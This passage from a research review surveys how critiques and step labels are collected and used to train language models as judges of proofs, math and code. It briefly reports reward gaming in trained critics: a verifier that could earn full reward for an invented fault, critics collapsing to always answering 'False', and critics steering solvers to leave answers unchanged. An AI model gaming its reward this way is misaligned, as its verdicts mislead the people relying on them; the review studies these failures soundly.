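Nearly all of these scores count the problems a model solves. Text with corrections could raise them without improving the model's judgement of anyone else's answers, for example by teaching it to try again after a failed attempt. In a Countdown game, checking an attempt only means comparing one number with the target, which is much easier than finding a fault in someone else's argument.

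Two experiments on existing models would test the ability to judge solutions more directly than another problem-solving score would. Researchers could give the same flawed solutions to the two versions of Llama that Gandhi and colleagues trained on rich and poor text, and ask each for the first wrong step. They could also repeat the iGSM probe on models pretrained with planted mistakes, to see whether it detects more than 60% of those models' own errors.

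The closest thing to such a test is another experiment by Tan and colleagues, who trained models to write a critical assessment and a verdict after each of their own answers. At first the models imitated assessments by a stronger model. For mathematics, training then rewarded verdicts that agreed with a rule-based check of the answer. The models ended up giving the same verdict every time unless the training examples included comparable numbers of good and bad answers.

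A model with 1.4 billion parameters learned to judge the safety of its own outputs, agreeing with a much stronger judge on about 89% of them. When it used its verdicts to choose among eight candidate texts, 98.2% of its choices were safe, compared with 99.4% when a model about 86 times larger chose. An 8-billion-parameter model that learned to judge its answers to mathematics problems also solved more problems, by an average of 4.7 percentage points on four tests. Choosing among eight answers by verdict beat the average answer by 2.0 to 8.6 points. But much of that gain is available without judging, because the most common of eight answers is usually better than a random one. Weighting a majority vote by the model's verdicts added only 0.7 to 2.6 points.

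## How have people written the missing critiques?

Ye and colleagues could use a program to insert mistakes because every mistake in iGSM breaks the same rule. Someone has to understand a real answer before criticizing it, which is slow and expensive. Since 2022, several research groups have paid people to do this. Some asked for written criticism, while others asked for a mark on each step or a grade for the whole answer.

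### Critiques of summaries

For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI hired contractors to criticize answers written by a model. The model's main task was to summarize one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In one example, the summary of a story about a King Steve from the video game Minecraft gives the setting as a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the answer should mention the video game.

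Annotators rated each answer from 1 to 7 and had to write at least one critique of any answer below 7. Each critique covered a single fault and was rated minor, medium, major or critical. Each level was meant to be about twice as severe as the one before. The dataset contains about 39,000 critiques, 17,000 of them about summaries, and 47,000 judgements of whether a model's critique was valid and helpful. The researchers computed the training loss only on the annotators' own words.

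Annotators then criticized summaries of long passages, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques in front of them. With the critiques, they found about 50% more faults and took only slightly longer. They found something to criticize in 78% of the model-written summaries when they had the critiques, compared with 54% when they didn't.

Saunders and colleagues tested whether people who see more criticism also accept more bad criticism. They had some annotators write misleading summaries with a hidden flaw and record the flaw. Other annotators found it 45% of the time when shown critiques and 27% of the time without them. The summaries' writers judged 71% of the assisted annotators' critiques valid, and 73% of the unassisted annotators' critiques, so the help barely changed the share of bad criticism.

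### The gap between judging and explaining

The same researchers compared a model's ability to write answers, to tell good answers from bad ones and to explain what is wrong with them. To put these abilities on one scale, they had the model write two answers to each question and keep one of them in different ways:

- **Generating:** keep the first answer. This is the baseline, with a win rate of 50%.
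- **Discriminating:** keep the answer that the model considers less likely to contain a flaw.
- **Critiquing:** have the model criticize both answers, have a person check whether each critique is valid and how severe the fault is, and keep the answer with the less serious fault.

The score is how often the kept answer beats the first one, counting ties as half. A perfect judge would keep the first answer half the time, which is a tie, and replace it with a better one the other half, so the maximum score is 75%.

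Both ways of choosing generally beat the baseline. For summaries, discriminating worked better than critiquing, by about the same margin for small and large models. Discriminating also worked better on a logic puzzle, but critiquing worked better for adding six-digit numbers and for multiple-choice reading questions. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have information about faults that they don't put into words.

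This is some evidence that scarcity isn't the whole explanation, because the gap remained after training on tens of thousands of critiques. But a model can pick the better answer without knowing what is wrong with the other one. For example, the researchers point out that it might recognize an annotator's writing style and guess that this person's answers tend to be faulty. The comparison also relies on human ratings of summaries, and the experiment with hidden flaws showed that people miss many of them.

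### Labels on each step

Marking each step of a solution takes less writing than a critique. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) describes PRM800K, a set of 800,000 step labels on 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 competition-style problems. A step is positive if it is correct and makes progress, neutral if it is correct and easy to check but makes no progress, and negative otherwise. For most of the data, the annotator stopped at the first negative step. Annotators could see the correct final answer but no reference solution, so that they wouldn't favor one route to the answer. Srivatsa and colleagues took the harder solutions in their error-finding test from PRM800K.

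The location of the first mistake gives more information than a verdict on the whole solution. A verdict of correct or incorrect gives at most 1 bit. In a ten-step solution, the first mistake can be in any of the ten steps or nowhere, so there are eleven possibilities, or at most about 3.5 bits. A model trained only on verdicts has to infer which step made a solution incorrect.

The researchers trained a critic to predict these labels. It scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps are correct, so steps at 0.98, 0.95 and 0.3 give about 0.28. Choosing among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the critic picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it chose a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a critic trained on whole-solution verdicts and 61.3% for taking the most common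 answer.

Those two critics had different training sets, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions, labeled by the large critic instead of human annotators. The models trained on step labels still performed better by a clear margin.

According to an appendix, the team fine-tuned GPT-4 on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text before training the large critic. About 500 million of those tokens were "critiques grading data" that GPT-4 had not seen in pretraining. The team doesn't say who or what wrote this data. They also didn't test its effect separately, but they left it out for the smaller models, which still benefited from step labels.

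### Drafts by a model, corrections by people

Correcting a critique is easier than writing one, so some researchers had a model write the first draft. Gu, Tafjord and Clark (2023), in *Digital Socrates*, collected critiques of explanations that models gave for their answers to science and common-sense questions. Each critique identifies the single most important flaw, makes a general and a specific suggestion, and scores the explanation from 0 to 5. It also puts the flaw in one of eight categories:

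- misunderstanding the question
- giving no real justification
- incorrect information
- missing information
- incorrect reasoning
- incomplete reasoning
- an answer that doesn't match the explanation
- irrelevant material

When solving 3(x − 2) = 12, the step 3x − 2 = 12 would probably count as incorrect reasoning, while "x = 14/3" with no steps shown would lack justification.

People worked on only some of the collection's 26,478 critiques. GPT-4 drafted the training critiques, crowd workers rated many of them, and two of the researchers rated or revised 198. Before training their own critics, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Gu and colleagues removed drafts that annotators had rated as poor. They found that 13% of correct answers came with a flawed explanation, which checking only the final answers would miss.

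Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a similar method to build *CRITICEVAL*, a test of critics. It covers nine tasks, including translation, mathematics and coding, and four kinds of judgement: criticizing one answer, comparing two, correcting one, and judging another critic's feedback. The researchers sorted answers by quality into low, medium, high and correct, and found that better answers were harder to criticize. This fits the trouble current models have with nearly correct proofs.

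Using a model to draft the reference critiques can bias such a test. GPT-4-turbo wrote the drafts, experts revised them, and GPT-4 scored other critiques against these references, which were fixed at 8 out of 10. GPT-4-turbo scored 7.84 for criticizing single answers, and the next best model in the main results scored 6.03. Some of that lead may come from GPT-4-turbo's critiques sharing a style with the references.

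### Experts grade proofs

These early collections are now mainly of historical interest, because the models people critiqued were far weaker than today's. As models improved, checking their work required people with more training, and much of the newer human annotation is of proofs.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) describes what is probably the largest openly available set of graded proofs. In four weeks, 13 judges, all former participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists in their countries' selection for it, graded 5,062 proofs by six models. They marked each proof correct or incorrect, gave a short reason and could comment on individual sentences. They marked 43% of the proofs correct. Two judges graded about 10% of the proofs independently and agreed on 90.4% of them.

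Dekoninck and colleagues then trained an open 8-billion-parameter model on part of the data by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its verdict matched the judge's. On 292 held-out proofs, its accuracy rose from 70.7% to 83.8%. With a majority vote over five attempts, it reached 88.1%, compared with 90.8% for GPT-5.

This result is some evidence against the version of the scarcity claim about form, which predicts that bare verdicts should help little, because the reward came from verdicts and not from the judges' reasons. But the model wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, whereas a model in pretraining would have to predict the word "Incorrect" from the proof alone. Part of the gain may also come from the model becoming stricter, since 64% of the test proofs were wrong and a judge that rejected every proof would score 64%.

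Partial credit is harder to predict. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) introduced IMO-GradingBench, which has 1,000 solutions to olympiad-level problems. Experts graded each solution from 0 to 7, and models had to sort them into correct, almost correct, partial and incorrect without a reference solution or grading guide. The best model, OpenAI's o3, classified 54.0% of them correctly. Guessing would get about 25%, because the four groups are about equal in size.

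The same team's automatic grader looked much better when judged by its average scores for 14 models, which had a correlation of 0.93 or more with the experts' averages. The grader had the reference solution and the grading guide, and errors on single proofs tend to cancel out when scores are averaged. A grader can therefore rank models well but misjudge too many proofs to be reliable for checking a particular one.

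For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had 48 experts spend more than 1,000 hours grading over 1,300 proofs in university mathematics. The experts gave each proof a score, a justification and marks showing where the errors were. Where possible, two experts graded each proof and a third settled disagreements. The team also tested seven models as judges, and several were too generous. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. Claude Opus 4.5's scores were up to 0.18 too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

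Research teams increasingly use small human-graded sets to choose a model to do the rest of the grading. *QED-Nano* (2026) used 438 human-graded solutions to 22 problems as one of two tests for choosing a grader to use in training, and chose GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that the best cheap open models match frontier models on pass-or-fail grading at 1% to 10% of the cost.

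### Reasons or bare marks

A critic that learns only from marks can get the mark right for the wrong reason. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, ran into this problem when they trained a verifier for proofs. Experts scored model-written proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors and 0 for fatal ones. The verifier wrote an analysis and a score s′, and its reward was

1 − |s′ − s|

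where s is the expert's score. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because its fourth lemma has a gap. A verifier that invents a fault in the second lemma and gives the proof 0 receives the full reward.

To prevent this, the experts also scored the verifier's analyses, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the faults were real and justified the score. Shao and colleagues trained a second model on those scores and multiplied the verifier's reward by the second model's rating of the analysis. In the example, a rating of 0 for the invented fault cancels the reward. An analysis that finds the real gap but gives the proof 0.5 earns half the full reward.

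Judging the verifier's reasons raised the average rating of its analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the ratings came from the same kind of model that the verifier had learned to satisfy. The proof-writing model trained with this verifier scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the top human score was 90. By the last two rounds of training, automatic labels had replaced the experts' entirely.

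### How much text people have written

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes what is probably the largest set of critiques known to come from people. More than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries, who weren't allowed to use language models, commented on 81,642 model responses to general, scientific, coding and multilingual requests. They began each comment by stating how helpful the response was, then gave reasons, and the comments average 438 characters. The researchers used the comments to train a critic, which supplied feedback to a second model that revised the answers.

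If each response has three comments, and a token is about four characters, the total is

81,642 × 3 × 438 ÷ 4 ≈ 27 million tokens

FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens, so adding all the HelpSteer3 comments to it would contribute about 1.8 tokens per million. Annotators would have to write 1.5 billion tokens, about 56 times as much as those comments contain, to bring criticism up to 0.01% of a corpus that size. Only 12% of the responses in HelpSteer3 concern science and mathematics, and the comments address general helpfulness, so the amount that explains errors in reasoning is smaller still.

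Expert criticism is scarcer and costs more. Gonzalez and colleagues' work took about 45 minutes per proof. At that rate, writing 1.5 billion tokens would take about 3.7 million hours if each justification were 300 tokens long, or around 1,800 people working full time for a year. Labeling every step takes longer. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports over 500 hours of annotation for its 200 solutions, or about two and a half hours each.

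Human annotation therefore can't change the make-up of a pretraining corpus much, but it can easily fill a post-training set. HelpSteer3 has more than three times as many tokens as the collection of reasoning-rich pages that changed Llama's behavior in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment. The Shepherd critic learned from only about 8,000 examples.

### Choosing what the annotators see

The proportion of correct answers in a training set affects how readily a critic rejects new ones. Suppose some feature of an answer is r times as common in flawed answers as in sound ones. A critic that has learned the proportions of its training set will estimate

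odds that the answer is flawed = r × (share of flawed answers ÷ share of sound answers)

Only 14% of the solutions in PRM800K end in a correct answer, so the second factor is about 6. If an answer's features don't favor either verdict (r = 1), a critic trained on whole-solution verdicts in those proportions would assign an 86% probability to a flaw. Lightman and colleagues recognized the problem and didn't train their whole-solution critic on PRM800K alone. The problem was smaller for their step-level critic because 73% of the individual steps were correct.

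In the Open Proof Corpus, the same factor is about 1.3. Dekoninck and colleagues aimed for roughly half of the proofs to be correct and added harder competitions when the models did too well. Gu and colleagues reached a similar balance by capping critiques that found no flaw at half of their training data. If developers know the proportions of correct and flawed work where they will use a critic, they can also correct its odds after training by dividing by the old factor and multiplying by the new one.

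PRM800K has so few correct solutions because its builders deliberately chose wrong ones. A critic learns little from obvious errors, so the team mostly showed annotators solutions that had a wrong final answer but that the current critic rated highly. In the experiments with smaller models, it took about 2.6 times as many labels on randomly chosen solutions to train an equally good critic.

The advantage of planted errors is that researchers know where they are. That let Saunders and colleagues measure how often people missed a flaw, which they couldn't have done with natural errors alone. But practice on planted errors may not carry over to natural ones, as Wu and colleagues found. Ospanov and colleagues kept the two kinds in separate sets, one of expert-graded proofs from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and one synthetic.

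### One error or all of them

Annotators also need a rule for labeling the steps after the first mistake. In the wrong solution to 3(x − 2) = 12, only the first line is a misunderstanding. The other two follow correctly from it, so whether they are marked as errors depends on the rule.

| Step | Stop at the first error | Mark everything after it wrong | Judge each step given the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
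| 3x − 2 = 12 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3x = 14 | No label | Wrong | Right |
| x = 14/3 | No label | Wrong | Right |

PRM800K mostly follows the first rule. Lightman and colleagues chose it because annotators who can't rely on the final answer have to look for the first mistake anyway, so the rule takes about as much work as judging the whole solution. Under this rule, the critic is not trained on the text after an error. *AutoPRM* (2024) also had annotators look for the first significant error, but it counted every later step as incorrect. A critic trained this way learns to track whether the solution has already gone wrong, and may reject a valid deduction such as the one from 3x − 2 = 12 to 3x = 14. Judging each step given the one before it teaches the critic to check deductions, but takes the most work.

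### Annotators miss errors too

If people overlook errors, then a critic trained on their labels may learn to overlook them as well. Most of the disagreements between judges in the Open Proof Corpus came from one of them missing an error, so clearer instructions couldn't have prevented them. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate how often a single judge is wrong by assuming that two judges err independently, each with probability p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

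0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

which gives p of about 5%. If that is right, most errors by single judges are easy to remove. A majority of three such judges would be wrong only about 0.7% of the time.

The estimate also changes how we should read the models' scores. If 5% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect critic would agree with only 95% of them. Let a be a critic's true accuracy and m its measured accuracy. If its mistakes are unrelated to the judges' mistakes, then

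m = a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p, and so a = (m − p)/(1 − 2p)

GPT-5's measured 90.8% would then correspond to a true accuracy of about 95%.

But judges don't err independently when an error is hard to see. Two judges who overlook the same gap agree with each other, so the agreement rate can't reveal it, and the true error rate is probably higher than 5%. If each person has a 27% chance of finding a hidden flaw in a summary, three people working separately will all miss it 39% of the time. If each has a 45% chance, as annotators did when a model helped them, all three will miss it 17% of the time.

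How researchers combine annotators' judgements affects which errors get recorded. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues collected three to five comments per response and kept the three that agreed most, because the outliers they inspected tended to be mistaken. That makes sense for judging helpfulness, but it could discard the comment from the only person who noticed a subtle error. If five annotators each independently have a 27% chance of finding a flaw, at least one finds it 79% of the time, but a majority finds it only about 13% of the time.

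If one objection were enough to establish a fault, many false ones would be accepted, so somebody has to check each claim. Shao and colleagues found that checking a claimed fault is easier than finding one from scratch, and they gave their experts several model-written analyses of each proof to review. The judges of the Open Proof Corpus worked with a model's list of possible gaps and said it made them faster and more accurate.

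Judges who see a model's list of faults may stop looking for others. Dekoninck and colleagues compared how often the judges agreed with the model's own verdicts before and after they began seeing its lists, and found no significant difference. This makes a large bias unlikely, but the judges and the model could have been missing the same errors all along.

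## Can models write the missing critiques?

Models can write critiques much faster than people, and many builders of critique data now rely on them. To keep out bad critiques, researchers can use a stronger model as the critic, merge the findings of several models, keep only critiques that agree with a known answer, or train the critic by reinforcement learning. As with the pretraining experiments, many of the results measure only how many problems a model solves. In this section, "judging" means giving correct verdicts or finding errors, and "solving" means getting problems right.

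### A stronger model as the critic

The simplest method is to have a strong model criticize existing answers. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) started with 50,000 questions from WebInstruct, a collection drawn from educational and quiz websites, mostly about mathematics. Older language models had extracted and tidied the answers, and many were wrong. GPT-4o received each question and answer, briefly explained whether the answer was correct, and ended with "right" or "wrong". The researchers then fine-tuned smaller models to produce the critique from the question and answer.

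For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on 50,000 answers of three kinds. The table gives the average percentage of problems the models solved on six mathematics tests.

| Fine-tuned on | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| Answers from the web collection | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
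| Answers written by GPT-4o | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| Critiques written by GPT-4o | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

The models trained on critiques solved the most problems, although this training didn't include writing solutions. The length of the critiques doesn't explain the gain, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B still scored 55.2 when trained only on critiques about as long as ordinary answers. This may be because a model often has to solve a problem to judge an answer to it, so critiquing answers also gives it practice in solving problems.

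It's less clear that the models became better judges. Wang and colleagues had their best model criticize its own solutions and try again, up to eight times, until it accepted one. On the MATH benchmark it solved 77.9% of problems this way and 78.8% without self-criticism. One problem was to count the pairs that can be made from four bowls and four glasses. The model approved a solution that gave 1 and, in another attempt, rejected the correct answer of 16.

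The critiques contained mistakes too. The researchers checked 50 by hand and found inaccuracies in about 20%. In one, GPT-4o approved (−5 ± i√4191)/86 as the roots of 43x²/5 + 5x + 28/5. The −5 should be −25, and the researchers' printed correction is also wrong. When the weaker GPT-4o-mini wrote the critiques instead, the average solving score fell from 57.1 to 52.0, still slightly above the score from training on GPT-4o's own answers.

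### Merging the findings of several models

If one critic makes mistakes, others may catch them. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, built a dataset on this idea. The models they used are now out of date, but the procedure is still a good example of the method:

1. Eleven models answered 10,700 requests, and the researchers kept three answers of different quality to each, for a total of 32,100.
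2. GPT-4 described each task and wrote criteria for judging it. It also wrote a reference answer, except for mathematics and code.
3. GPT-4 and three other models each listed the faults in every answer, with their location, severity and a suggested repair. They couldn't see each other's lists, because the researchers had found that other critiques easily influence a critic.
4. GPT-4 sorted all the claimed faults into seven quality categories, discarded or corrected the bad ones, and merged the rest into a single critique.

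A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on this dataset outperformed models fine-tuned on other critique datasets on two benchmarks of judging, by an average of 21.5% on CRITICEVAL, which Lan and colleagues had also built, and 22.5% on CriticBench. Some of the other datasets were more than three times larger, and at least one was more than eight times larger, so the quality of critiques seems to matter more than the number, at least at this scale.

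The researchers then used pairs of better and worse critiques for reinforcement learning. To check each pair's ranking, they had four small models each revise the answer eight times using each critique. They kept a pair only if the critique ranked higher also led to better revisions. This stage added 6.3 points on CRITICEVAL but only 0.5 on CriticBench.

The trained model may have an advantage on CRITICEVAL because GPT-4 sorted its training critiques and also scores critiques in that test. More generally, merging can remove a mistake that only one critic makes, but a mistake that all four make will probably survive.

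### Keeping critiques that match a known answer

Researchers can check the verdict of a model-written critique against an answer key, without relying on another model's opinion. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) recorded the solutions that a model wrote while it was learning to solve mathematics problems. They then gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each question with its reference solution and one of the recorded solutions. They told it to analyze the recorded solution step by step without mentioning the reference, and to end with "True" if the final answer was correct and "False" otherwise. They kept only the critiques with the right verdict, which left more than 100,000 for each of the two critics they trained.

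The filter checks the verdict but not the reasons for it. The researchers read 30 critiques from each of the two datasets and found 80.0% and 76.7% of them accurate. With only 30 critiques, a result of 80% is compatible with a true share of about 63% to 90%.

The example Yang and colleagues print shows how a faulty reason gets through. The problem is to find the fewest games that 16 teams must play so that any three teams include two that have already met. The critique correctly rejects the answer 65 and gives the right one, 56, but it misstates the condition. If we link each pair of teams that haven't met, the condition is that no three teams are all linked to each other, not that every three teams include a linked pair.

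The researchers fine-tuned their critics on these critiques before any reinforcement learning, because the base models produced almost no usable critiques and sometimes repeated the instructions or copied out the solution. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct verdicts. At first, about 75% of the training solutions were wrong, so the critic soon learned to answer "False" every time. Training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions fixed this, as it had for Tan and colleagues.

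The main test used a critic's verdicts to improve problem solving. A solver wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the verdicts determined each solution's weight in a vote. The table gives the percentage of problems each method got right.

| How the answer was chosen | 1.5-billion-parameter solver | 7-billion-parameter solver |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 55.7 | 61.8 |
| Critic from *Critique Fine-Tuning* | 55.6 | 61.7 |
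| New critic, fine-tuned on critiques | 55.5 | 62.2 |
| New critic, after reinforcement learning | 58.2 | 63.0 |

Critiques alone added almost nothing to a simple vote, and GPT-4o's 50,000 critiques did no better than the small model's. The clearest gains came after the training that rewarded correct verdicts.

Another test is closer to pure judging. The system could decline to answer, and it earned 1 point for a right answer, lost 1 for a wrong answer and got 0 for declining. With the smaller solver, the average score (multiplied by 100) was 11.4 for a simple vote, which takes the most common answer among 16 solutions, 20.5 for the fine-tuned critic and 32.7 after reinforcement learning. This overstates the critics' advantage, because the vote never declined, though it could have been set to decline whenever the solutions disagreed widely.

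### Rewarding useful repairs and correct verdicts

A critic can also learn from the effects of its critiques. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to programming with a method called CTRL. One model writes a program, the critic comments on it, and the first model revises it. The critic earns a reward if the revised program passes all the tests.

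Before this stage, the researchers needed reasonable initial critiques. They ran the programs and gave the model the results as hints, such as the error message from a failed test. They then fine-tuned the critic on the resulting critiques with the hints removed, so that it had to learn to find faults without running the programs.

On CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems, Qwen2.5-Coder solved 7.9% of the problems on its own and 8.4% after revising its programs using its own critiques. When it could see the test results while writing its critiques, it solved 11.8%. Critiques from the trained critic also raised the score to 11.8%, without the critic seeing any test results, and to 15.2% after three rounds of criticism and revision. The critic also raised GPT-4o's score from 20.6% to 23.0%, although GPT-4o was the stronger programmer. Across three programming benchmarks, however,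 GPT-4o's average rose only from 43.5% to 44.8%.

Rewarding repairs made the critic more useful but did not make its verdicts much more accurate. Its average F1 for recognizing passing and failing programs rose from 61.2 to 68.6 after fine-tuning on the critiques written with test results, and then only to 69.1 after reinforcement learning.

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that if the only reward is for a correct revised answer, a critic can do well by encouraging the solver to leave its answers alone, which protects the right ones but leaves the wrong ones uncorrected. When they gave extra reward for turning wrong answers into right ones, the critic became too aggressive and led the solver to change correct answers into wrong ones. In each case, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, correct or incorrect, and worse at judging the other.

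Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, the critic earned 1 point for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. In the second, its reward was

(1 if the revised answer is correct) + 0.2 × (1 if the verdict is correct)

with a penalty for drifting too far from the critic that came out of the first stage. The critic started from 6,000 critiques, with no stronger model to supply them. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems (MATH) and grade-school problems (GSM8K). "Judging" is the percentage of correct verdicts, and "solving" is the percentage of correct answers after revision.

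| Critic | MATH, judging | MATH, solving | GSM8K, judging | GSM8K, solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.7 | – | 75.7 |
| Fine-tuned on critiques | 67.6 | 51.8 | 79.4 | 78.8 |
| CTRL (reward for repairs) | 71.4 | 53.9 | 83.4 | 81.4 |
| *Critique-RL* (two stages) | 85.2 | 58.4 | 90.4 | 87.7 |

We should compare the judging scores with what a critic would get by giving every answer the same verdict. The solver was right on 75.7% of the GSM8K problems, so a critic that accepted every answer would score 75.7%, and the fine-tuned critic scored less than 4 points higher. On MATH, a critic that rejected every answer would score 54.3%. A poor critic can also make solving less accurate. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, the fine-tuned critic lowered solving accuracy from 63.4% to 59.5%, while the critic trained in two stages raised it to 65.7%.

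In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced a fifth of the programming exercises in the solver's own training with ones in which it had to say whether another model's program was correct. A program counted as correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests, to allow for tests that ran out of time, so some faulty programs were labeled "True". The table gives Qwen3-4B's average score on programming benchmarks, which measures solving.

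| Share of exercises that involved judging | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 45.7 |
| 20% | 47.2 |
| 50% | 46.2 |
| 100% | 44.5 |

Ruan and colleagues found that some practice in judging helped their model write programs, but training it only on judging was worse than giving it no judging practice. The model didn't become a reliable judge of its own finished programs. The researchers had it write ten programs per problem and criticize each one 64 times, then chose the program with the most favorable verdicts, but this didn't improve its score.

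### Criticism of single steps

All of these rewards apply to whole answers, but a useful critic should also find the step where an answer goes wrong. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to follow each step of its own solution with a short critique and a score of 1 or 0. GPT-5 provided examples by criticizing the model's solutions step by step. Of 10,000 solutions, 5,056 passed checks on length, format and whether GPT-5's score for the final answer matched the answer key.

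The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and, in the full version, correct scores for the final answer. Although nobody labeled the steps in between, the critique reward raised the share of wrong steps that the model caught from 31.6% to 57.3%, but the share of sound steps it accepted fell from 93.9% to 85.1%. These figures rely on another model, GPT-5-mini, to decide which steps were wrong. GPT-5-mini agreed with the answer key on about 90% of final answers, and with step labels by Claude Opus 4.7 on 88.1% of the steps the researchers compared.

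About 19% of the steps were wrong. For every 100 steps, the critic caught about 11 of the 19 wrong ones and flagged about 12 of the 81 sound ones, so roughly half of its objections were false alarms.

The model caught 42.6% of the errors in its final answers with the critique reward and 21.2% without it, as judged against the answer key. After fine-tuning on GPT-5's critiques alone, it had caught only 11.4%. Those critiques seem to have taught it the form of criticism but little of the judgement, though 5,056 examples is a small set. The score for solving problems rose from 41.2% for the base model to 48.4% for the full version. It was almost the same, 48.5%, when the model skipped the critiques, so writing them didn't help it solve the problem at hand.

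*Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) applied step-by-step criticism to agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, such as changing an airline booking or buying a product online. Gemma 4 31B, an open model, reviewed every step taken by four student models. It could see information hidden from the students, including reference actions and the criteria for success. For each wrong step, it wrote a critique and the action the student should have taken. The researchers left the mistake in the training text and trained the student to produce the critique, the corrected action or both.

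The study measured the share of tasks completed, so its results concern solving tasks. Training on the critique alone beat training on the corrected action alone for all four student models on both sets of tasks, by an average of 5.0 points. That average includes a 17.7-point lead for one student in online shopping, and without it the average is about 3. Training on both the critique and the correction did best in most cases, and beat the usual method of replacing the mistake with the correct action by an average of 8.4 points.

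### How can a poor judge write good critiques?

Training models on critiques written by models works, which needs explaining. If models judge poorly because they have seen too little criticism, their own critiques should be poor too, and models trained on those critiques should learn the same faults.

One answer is that answer keys and program tests bring in outside information. Like the label "6 is false" in the example with whole numbers, an answer key gives a verdict that doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so the model has to supply only the reasons.

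But a filter based on verdicts lets many bad reasons through. Suppose a critic properly understands a share u of the answers it judges, guesses on the rest, and guesses correctly half the time. Among the critiques that survive the filter, the share based on real understanding is

u / (u + (1 − u)/2) = 2u/(1 + u)

The filter raises this share to 67% if u is 50%, but to only 33% if u is 20%. The check is even weaker if the critic can see the reference solution, as in the study by Yang and colleagues, because the critic can get the verdict right by comparing two final answers. Checking whether a revision succeeds is a better test of the reasons, but a solver may succeed after a useless critique because it tried again.

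Another answer is that the teacher is usually stronger than the student, as when GPT-4o teaches 7-billion-parameter models or GPT-5 teaches a 1.5-billion-parameter one. This doesn't explain where the teacher's ability came from, and it doesn't help the developer of the strongest model. A stronger teacher also isn't essential. Neither Xi and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues used one, and Gemma 4 31B improved by learning from its own critiques. Its success rate rose from 65.1% to 69.4% on customer-service tasks and from 53.1% to 61.0% on shopping tasks. However, a second round of the same training brought the customer-service rate back down to 65.4%.

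The remaining answer is that the models already had an unused ability to judge. These critics must have given some correct verdicts and useful advice before reinforcement learning began, or the rewards would have had nothing to strengthen. On this view, the new critiques mainly show a model what form criticism takes, and the rewards train it to use that ability.

We think the answer keys explain the most. The largest gains in judging came from rewarding correct verdicts, in some cases where imitating critiques had achieved little. The idle-ability explanation also fits, since a weak ability and a reliable source of verdicts may both be necessary. Critique text is no longer scarce in post-training, because models can produce as much as developers want, but trustworthy verdicts are harder to get.

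### What is lost without an answer key

Zeng and colleagues repeated the customer-service experiment with three student models, but hid the reference actions and success criteria from the critic. Training on critiques and corrections then raised the students' success rates by an average of 7.3 points over the base models, compared with 14.8 points when the critic had this information. Using a more detailed prompt made much less difference than providing the hidden information.

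Even when trained with an answer key, a critic can learn to overlook bad reasoning. Suppose a pupil solves 3(x − 2) = 12 by writing 3x − 2 = 12, then 3x = 18, then x = 6. The first line is wrong, but a second mistake cancels it out. A critic that rejects the solution because of its first line disagrees with the key, so a filter would discard its critique and a reward for correct verdicts would give it nothing. A critic that approves the whole solution would get the full reward. Gu and colleagues found such cases.

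An answer key can't show whether a proof is valid, because the statement to prove is fixed in advance and even an invalid attempt ends with the right conclusion. Verifiers for proofs, such as those of Kong and colleagues and Shao and colleagues, therefore start from experts' marks. Shao and colleagues later switched to automatic labels, so a limited number of expert verdicts may be enough to start training a critic. But the automatic labels would probably also miss any kind of error that both the experts and the model missed at the start.

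## Why can models that have seen little criticism find errors at all?

The critics that improved when rewarded for correct verdicts must already have had some ability to judge. If that ability came from pretraining, a model that has only been pretrained should correct some mistakes. Shah, Rushton and colleagues at Essential AI tested this in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), using OLMo-2, an open family of models with published checkpoints (copies saved during pretraining).

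### Correcting errors during pretraining

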